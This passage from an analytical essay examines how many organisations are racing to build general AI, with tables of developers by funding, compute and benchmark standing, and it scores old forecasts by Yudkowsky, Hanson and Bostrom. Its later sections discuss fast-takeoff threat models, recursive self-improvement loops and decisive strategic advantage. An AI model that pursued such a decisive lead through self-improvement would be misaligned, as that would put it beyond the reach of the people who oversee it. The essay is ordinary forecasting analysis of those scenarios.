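| Raised or committed $1 billion | End of 2025; announcements and press reports | 20 | 18 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, Mistral, Moonshot, Reflection, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, xAI, Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tencent | Apple, Baichuan, DeepSeek, Humain, MiniMax, Zhipu |
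| Trained a model with 10²⁵ operations | June 2025; Epoch AI | 12 | 10 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI, Zhipu | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Within eight points of the best model | Mid-June 2026; Epoch AI | 5 | 3 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Alibaba, Zhipu |
| Has held first place | March 2023 to November 2026; Epoch AI, Bogaart and colleagues | 3 | 1 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | None |

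A developer can pass one test and fail another that looks easier. Aramco and Zhipu trained models at GPT-4's scale but aren't among the 20 developers that clearly pass the funding test. Aramco could afford $1 billion but hasn't published a commitment of that size to general models. DeepSeek was among the best-known AI developers in the world in 2025, yet it narrowly misses two of the tests and is outside the eight-point range on the third.

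The dates in the table differ, so changes in the field could explain part of the range. Looking only at 2025 removes that problem. By the end of the year, 20 organisations had raised or committed $1 billion, or 26 with the borderline cases. Twelve had trained a model at GPT-4's scale by June, and Alibaba probably joined them in September. At the end of December, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each had a model within eight points of the best on the index, and DeepSeek missed by less than a tenth of a point. Only OpenAI and Google led the index during the year.

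In 2025, about two dozen organisations were making expensive attempts to build general AI, but only a handful were near the front. The count would be higher if it included every declared project, since the 2020 survey found 72, and hardly any of those had $1 billion to spend at the time.

The mix of start-ups and established companies also depended on the test. Of the 18 entrants by the funding test, nine were start-ups and nine were established technology companies. Of the three near the front in June 2026, Anthropic and xAI were start-ups and Meta was an established company. Anthropic, the only entrant ever to take first place, was about three years old when it first did so.

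## Which arguments for a small number failed, held or remain untested

Anthropic first took the lead about three years after its founders had left OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the early picture of one gifted team guarding a private theory. But only three developers have ever led Epoch's index, so the people who expected a small number weren't simply wrong. They had seven main arguments, which have fared very differently:

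| Argument | Who held it | What it predicted | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people can find the needed insights | Yudkowsky | One team would have ideas that its rivals lacked | Small groups had several of the main ideas, but published them | Failed as a limit on contenders |
| Money can't replace understanding | Yudkowsky, Pennachin and Goertzel | Rich projects without a theory would stall | The best general models came from very large training runs | Failed so far |
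| Incompatible designs keep gains local | Yudkowsky | Projects couldn't use each other's improvements | Nearly every developer adopted the transformer | Failed for methods, partly held for trained models |
| Leaders can keep secrets | Yudkowsky | A leader could hide its key ideas until it had won | Rivals caught up within months | Failed over years, untested over weeks |
| Few groups care to try | Pennachin and Goertzel, describing their own time | Only a small community would compete | Investors and large companies rushed in | Failed |
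| Cost excludes most groups | Bostrom, for most routes | A few large projects would be in contention | About 20 developers had $1 billion, and a handful were near the front | Held |
| A fast takeoff ends the race | Yudkowsky, Bostrom | The first success would leave rivals no time | No such takeoff has occurred | Untested |

Nobody has built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, so even the judgment that some arguments failed is provisional. Some of them could still prove right if AGI comes from a method that works very differently from today's.

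### How the recipe became public

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper. It is a neural network that weighs how relevant each word in a passage is to the others, and it runs efficiently on chips that do many calculations at once. Anyone could read the paper and build a transformer, but they could learn little from it about how much better a far bigger one would be.

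Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI supplied that guide in January 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. The loss fell smoothly as training computation, C, increased. It was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times as much computation cut it by about 11 per cent. The pattern held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's depth relative to its width made little difference.

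A company could now run a series of small experiments and estimate what a huge training run would achieve before paying for it. OpenAI demonstrated this in May 2020 with GPT-3. It had largely the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters (175 billion), and it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Kaplan's team could not fully explain why the curve was so smooth, but they could still use it. This was direct evidence against the claim that money can't replace understanding.

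Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the computation should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. After training more than 400 models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in March 2022 that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used roughly the same amount of computation. DeepMind published this too, so newcomers could avoid a mistake that had wasted a great deal of the leaders' computing time.

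These papers persuaded specialists, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, persuaded almost everybody else. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Before ChatGPT, a founder who wanted a billion dollars to build general AI had to convince investors that the method would work and that people would pay for the result. Its release made both much easier to argue, and it was no longer plausible that few groups would care to try.

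Newcomers could also build on released models instead of working from papers. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama models in February 2023, and somebody leaked them to the public about a week later. In July Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. 01.AI, a start-up in Beijing, used Llama's architecture for its Yi models but trained them from scratch. This is close to Hanson's prediction that developers would converge on common designs.

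Experienced staff brought new companies knowledge that the papers left out. At least four of the ten people who wrote Kaplan's paper went on to help found Anthropic, so people who had measured the scaling curve at one company soon used it at another. Anthropic could also rent computers from Google and Amazon, which both invested in it, instead of building its own data centres. Renting weakened the argument from cost, but only for start-ups that could raise the money to do it.

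### Insight and money

Yudkowsky's estimate of about ten missing insights has held up better than his belief that one team might keep the decisive ones to itself. Several important ideas came from a few people. Three researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and eight wrote Google's transformer paper. But the transformer did not give Google a lasting monopoly. OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 and GPT-4 before Google had a comparable product.

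Whether progress took ten insights or thousands still depends on what counts as an insight. Sam Altman has described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which sounds like Hanson's view. Yudkowsky's side can answer that the transformer is a simple idea, and that most of what followed was more computation and careful engineering. Both the large ideas and many of the small ones became available to rivals, which matters more for the number of contenders than how many insights there were.

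On money, Yudkowsky guessed during the debate that a mind about as capable as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. He was talking about running a mind, which takes far less computation than training one, and people can now run fairly capable language models on a laptop. He also expected better algorithms to matter much more than better hardware, but between 2012 and 2020 the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

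Some readers of the debate think that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have advanced AI more than sending today's chips, because people who knew the algorithms would soon have built the hardware. That may be right, but the papers would have taken a long time to help. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, could do about 10¹⁵ a second, so training GPT-3 on it would have taken roughly ten years. A small team with complete instructions would still have had to wait for better machines or find a very rich sponsor.

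Yudkowsky offered a defence in 2021, writing that AI's dependence on enormous amounts of computation reflected the limits of the researchers, not a basic fact about computer science. He may be right that cleverer people could build AI more cheaply. But a forecast of the number of projects has to be based on the researchers who exist, and so far they have progressed fastest with a lot of money.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed directly about AI spending in September 2021. Christiano guessed that companies were then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected the figure to reach something like trillions before AI transformed the economy. A newcomer with a clever idea would then compete with an industry that had already invested trillions. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By 2025, spending had risen steeply toward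 Christiano's figure but hadn't reached it.

### Shared designs and short-lived secrets

The argument from incompatible designs depended on the variety of approaches Yudkowsky saw at AGI conferences in 2008, and that variety has largely disappeared. Language, image and speech systems now often use versions of the transformer, so an improvement to it can help nearly every developer at once. Yudkowsky had already softened his view by the 2011 Jane Street debate, where he acknowledged that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques.

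His argument is stronger if it is about what a trained model has learned. Two language models that started from different random settings store their knowledge differently, and nobody can simply copy a skill from one to the other. Averaging two models' weights can combine their abilities, but generally only if both began as copies of the same model. Developers also discard much of their earlier work and train new models from scratch.

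But there is a cheap way around this barrier. In March 2023 a group at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest Llama model on them for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, picked up much of the OpenAI model's way of following instructions, though far from all of its ability. The two models didn't need compatible designs because the examples were written in English. Yudkowsky had described AIs that think in different languages, and overlooked the possibility that they might all learn human language and pass on skills through it.

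Companies have tried harder to keep their methods secret since investment in AI grew. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training computation, partly because of competition. In September 2024 it released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Despite OpenAI's secrecy, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025, along with its weights and a description of the method.

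A similar delay occurred earlier with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which Yudkowsky cited as something only DeepMind knew how to put together. DeepMind showed its results in November 2020 but didn't publish the full method until July 2021. By then a university group led by David Baker, partly by following the outline DeepMind had given, had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

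In both cases rivals could see what the new system did, so they knew the approach worked and was worth copying. A team that showed nobody its results might stay ahead for longer but would have trouble raising money, though Safe Superintelligence is an exception. Large teams also make secrecy harder. By one count, OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 includes about 290 different people, some of whom have since worked for competitors.

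Whether a delay of four to eight months limits the number of contenders depends on the speed of takeoff. Between 2020 and 2026, when each new generation of models took many months, it did little to keep the number down. It would be more than enough if the decisive improvement took three weeks. The argument from secrecy therefore failed in those years, but nobody has tested it in the fast takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind.

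### The price of staying near the front

The argument that few groups want to build AGI was fairly accurate when Pennachin and Goertzel described their small community, but it was a poor forecast. Researchers had avoided AGI because it seemed disreputable and unlikely to pay, and both reasons disappeared quickly once general models became useful. The level of interest could always change, unlike the amount of computation a given method requires.

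Cost has been a better guide, though people often underestimate it. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million in rented computing time, and said at the time that this left out earlier experiments and salaries. Taken alone, the figure makes the frontier look open to any successful start-up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments. Others have found similar ratios at Chinese companies. At that ratio, V3's total research computing would have cost about $56 million, excluding salaries.

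Staying near the front costs more than getting there once. Cunningham and colleagues report that the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company would need about 36 times as much computing power after three years to keep the same share. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have also grown two- to threefold a year. A start-up can raise one very large round and still drop out within a year, as Inflection effectively did.

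Money alone isn't enough to take the lead. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple could all have outspent Anthropic in 2023, and none of them has led the index. Bostrom's argument explains why few projects lead better than it explains which ones do. It also explains little about the total number of attempts, because investors have funded many companies that will probably never lead.

Cost keeps most groups away from the current frontier, but not from the frontier of a few years ago, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to match a past model. By one measure in the same paper, the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If AGI turns out to need no more than an existing model plus cheap refinements, the number of potential builders could rise quickly.

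### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor reviewed the whole Hanson-Yudkowsky debate to see whose predictions had done better. The contributor used only that collection, to avoid picking only the best or worst things either man had ever said, and judged each disagreement by whose readers would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years.

Of the five disagreements that seemed fairly clear, Yudkowsky won two, on Cyc, the hand-coded store of knowledge, and on whether AI would arrive before brain emulation. Hanson won the other three, on whether AI systems could share what they had learned, whether improvements to one would help others, and how much computing power mattered. Two more disagreements were too vague to judge, on how much existing human knowledge an AI would need and whether simple designs would work across many fields. On one reading, the question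 about simple designs was the old dispute over whether AI would take a few insights or many, and there the scorer leaned towards Hanson. The scorer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, though a reader who weighted the items differently could reasonably call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

Some readers objected to that result. One would have sided with Yudkowsky on sharing knowledge, because developers reuse so little of each other's trained models. Another thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning shouldn't have worked at all, since he expected intelligence to require much separate engineering for different skills.

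Yudkowsky has drawn a similar lesson from the same events. In September 2021 he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. He conceded that he had been wrong, but thought his view had been too close to Hanson's, because systems like GPT-3 were simpler and more general than even he had expected. The LessWrong scorer searched the debate for one prediction that Yudkowsky remembered making about this and couldn't find it, although Yudkowsky had made related ones.

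Hanson made serious forecasting errors. He thought brain emulation was slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first, but it seems about as distant now as it did in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the later debate, suggests that this made Hanson's position less relevant and that Christiano took over as the main defender of gradual progress. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Hanson also admired the size of Cyc's collection of facts and expected serious AI projects to import them, but no leading language model needed to.

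These misses bear on the number of projects because a newcomer would have found it very hard to match a project built on decades of hand-coded knowledge. Hanson also expected the last stage of one kind of emulation project to need a large consortium. Learning from text removed the need for hand-coding, and much of the knowledge Hanson thought an AI would need was already on the internet, where any developer could collect it. He was right that accumulated human knowledge would matter, but wrong about how hard it would be to put into a machine.

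The three points that Hanson won matter more for the number of contenders than the two he lost. Shared methods and a heavy need for computing power both make it harder for an isolated small team to succeed, whereas the failure of Cyc doesn't favour such a team over a large company. Still, Hanson expected useful intelligence to come from a great mass of details, and Yudkowsky expected a fairly simple design that a few people could run cheaply. The actual method was simple enough for dozens of groups to copy but so expensive that only a few could stay at the front, a combination neither man had expected.

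### A method nobody has found yet

The old argument from insight can still hold if today's models aren't the way to AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case that they aren't. He expects that large language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers scale or adjust them, and thinks somebody will eventually discover a different kind of algorithm, closer to how the human brain learns. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him about language models.

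Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Much of the cortex seems to use one repeating design, which starts with little specific knowledge and learns the rest. That design fits in a small genome, and it let people invent farming, science and computers without any further change to the brain. Researchers have dozens of theories of how the cortex works but have not turned any of them into a program that does what the cortex does. Byrnes takes this to mean that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

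One might expect rich companies to have already found such an algorithm if it existed. He admits that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but it happens, as with wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, but whose proof could still turn out to be simple.

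The numbers he gives for the new method are striking:

- Training a system to human level would need about one consumer graphics card, a thousandth or less of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take somewhere between zero and 30 person-years of research.
- The same step would take no more than about two years on the calendar, and perhaps a single training run.

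He acknowledges that these are guesses, based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. They make it plausible that a small team could build AGI without recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could happen but wouldn't make much difference. The new system would do little that people noticed until shortly before it could do nearly everything.

Yet Byrnes thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. The number of contenders would stay small only until the method was published. He also thinks progress toward AGI comes mainly from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, so the discoverer's closest rivals would probably have read most of the same work.

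A large laboratory might overtake the discoverer during that gap. Thirty person-years of work would take ten people three years, but 300 people only about five weeks if they could divide it perfectly. Research rarely divides that well, so the real advantage would be smaller. At the low end of his range, where almost no extra work is needed, a larger staff wouldn't help. The small team's chances therefore depend on how well it hides its first success, which it would be strongly tempted to announce.

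Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* raises a similar objection about computing power. Much of the history of deep learning was spent scaling up training, which the large laboratories have already done. If somebody invents a new method in 2030, any of these laboratories could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. A small group might have the idea, but the contenders would be much the same companies as before.

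That objection is strong if the new method benefits from scale, but weaker if a single graphics card is enough. The same essay also argues that the large laboratories won't risk pursuing a new method while language models keep improving with scale. If so, a small group working on something else might have little competition until it succeeded.

In July 2026, Byrnes added a note about another objection, that a new method should need a long series of algorithmic improvements because language models did. He thinks people exaggerate the length of that series, and that much of it came from language models' heavy use of data and computation, which his brain-like system wouldn't share. Nobody can check this until somebody builds the system. His claim about language models is easier to test, and he expects an answer fairly soon. If language models reach superintelligence first, his argument no longer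 matters to the race.

### Small teams with rich sponsors

A weaker version of the small-team view is that a few people inside a large company might account for most of its lead, because contributions to research are very unequal. This version doesn't depend on a new kind of AI. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors, and probably only some of them were essential.

In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, one participant thought that he and eight other smart people could build a system near the frontier within one or two years, since training then cost around $10 million. Another replied that budgets and teams were growing, and that each researcher's share of the influence was shrinking even as the work became more important. Ten months later, when someone cited the number of contributors to GPT-4, the first participant accepted it as evidence against his view, but he still expected many small groups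 to stay within about a year of the frontier.

The two views are compatible if the small team has a rich employer. A dozen people at OpenAI or Google can try an idea on thousands of chips, which they couldn't do without such an employer. Yudkowsky would then have been right that exceptional people matter but wrong about where they would work. This wouldn't change the number of organisations, but anyone trying to identify who might leave and start a serious competitor would need to look at the people in that small team.

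Safe Superintelligence is the clearest attempt to combine a small team and a large budget in one company. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three builders of AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence. When it raised $1 billion that September, it had about ten employees and no product or published results.

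Sutskever's reasons are close to the old argument from insight, except that he pairs research with large computers. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him dividing recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling up to 2025. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's best-known AI researcher, also thinks that scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI. Transformer points out that scaling still works very well and that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon.

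Sutskever's funding shows that investors take insight seriously, though it doesn't show that he has the right one. His reputation rests on work that helped prove the value of scale. Few unknown researchers with an equally good idea could have raised as much, so his funding is better evidence for a small number of well-connected contenders than for a lone genius. His company is also hard to count because it has no public model to test. It could be years behind the leaders or ahead of them, and Epoch's index wouldn't show which.

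### Whether AI-run research would lengthen the lead

The argument from a fast takeoff works only if an AI speeds up its own developer's research more than everybody else's. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues studied the first part of this condition, whether AI speeds up its developer's research. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. But improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which counteracts this loop.

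They asked when the loop would be strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. The answer depends on E, the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when existing algorithms become 1 per cent better, counting every route through the loop. If E is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which they call self-sustaining acceleration; if E is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.

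They measured capability with Epoch's index and calculated that E passes 1 when each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore has about 60 per cent of the strength it would need, though the figure has been rising. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

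Their condition also bears on whether the leader's advantage in a race grows or shrinks, although they didn't measure gaps between companies. Suppose two laboratories have equal and constant staff and chips and share nothing, but one has better algorithms. If E is below 1, progress slows as the easy ideas are used up. The leader has used up more of them, so it improves at a slower rate than the follower, and the gap between them shrinks in percentage terms. If E is above 1, progress accelerates, so the leader improves faster and the gap widens. In both cases the follower stays the same number of months behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's cars.

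On current estimates, AI-run research alone shouldn't let a leader keep widening its lead over an equally equipped rival, but it can still be a considerable advantage. If each point raises research output by 9 per cent, a developer eight points ahead would get about twice as much research from the same people and chips, provided that each company used only its own models. But companies can also rent each other's models, so a leader would need a private model eight points better than the best one on the market to have a twofold advantage over rivals that use it. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and few companies would willingly keep a profitable model off the market for so long.

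Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop further. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce temporary spurts of growth. If two parts each use half of the computation and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one, the total only halves. Progress then stalls until something improves the other part. The leader might pull ahead by going through such a spurt first, but the follower could catch up during the stall. AI researchers may also have to wait for experiments to finish, in which case a laboratory with more chips would benefit more than one with a slightly better model.

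The faster loop might also be narrow, with AI becoming very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but improving more slowly at tasks that are hard to judge. The leading project would then have a growing advantage in AI research without an equal advantage in business or war. That wouldn't be the decisive strategic advantage Bostrom described, at least not immediately.

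The leading company could use its revenue to extend its lead without a takeoff. A company with a better model earns more, buys more chips and trains a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that individual companies already benefit from this loop. But the loop favours the company that sells the most, which isn't always the one with the best model, and investors can help a weaker rival by paying for its chips. It is also slower than a loop that runs entirely in software, because it requires making chips and building data centres.

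The companies hold the most useful evidence. Most outside estimates of how fast algorithms improve fall between about threefold and tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of a laboratory's research budget is spent running AI systems as researchers. They have asked the companies to publish that figure, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces.
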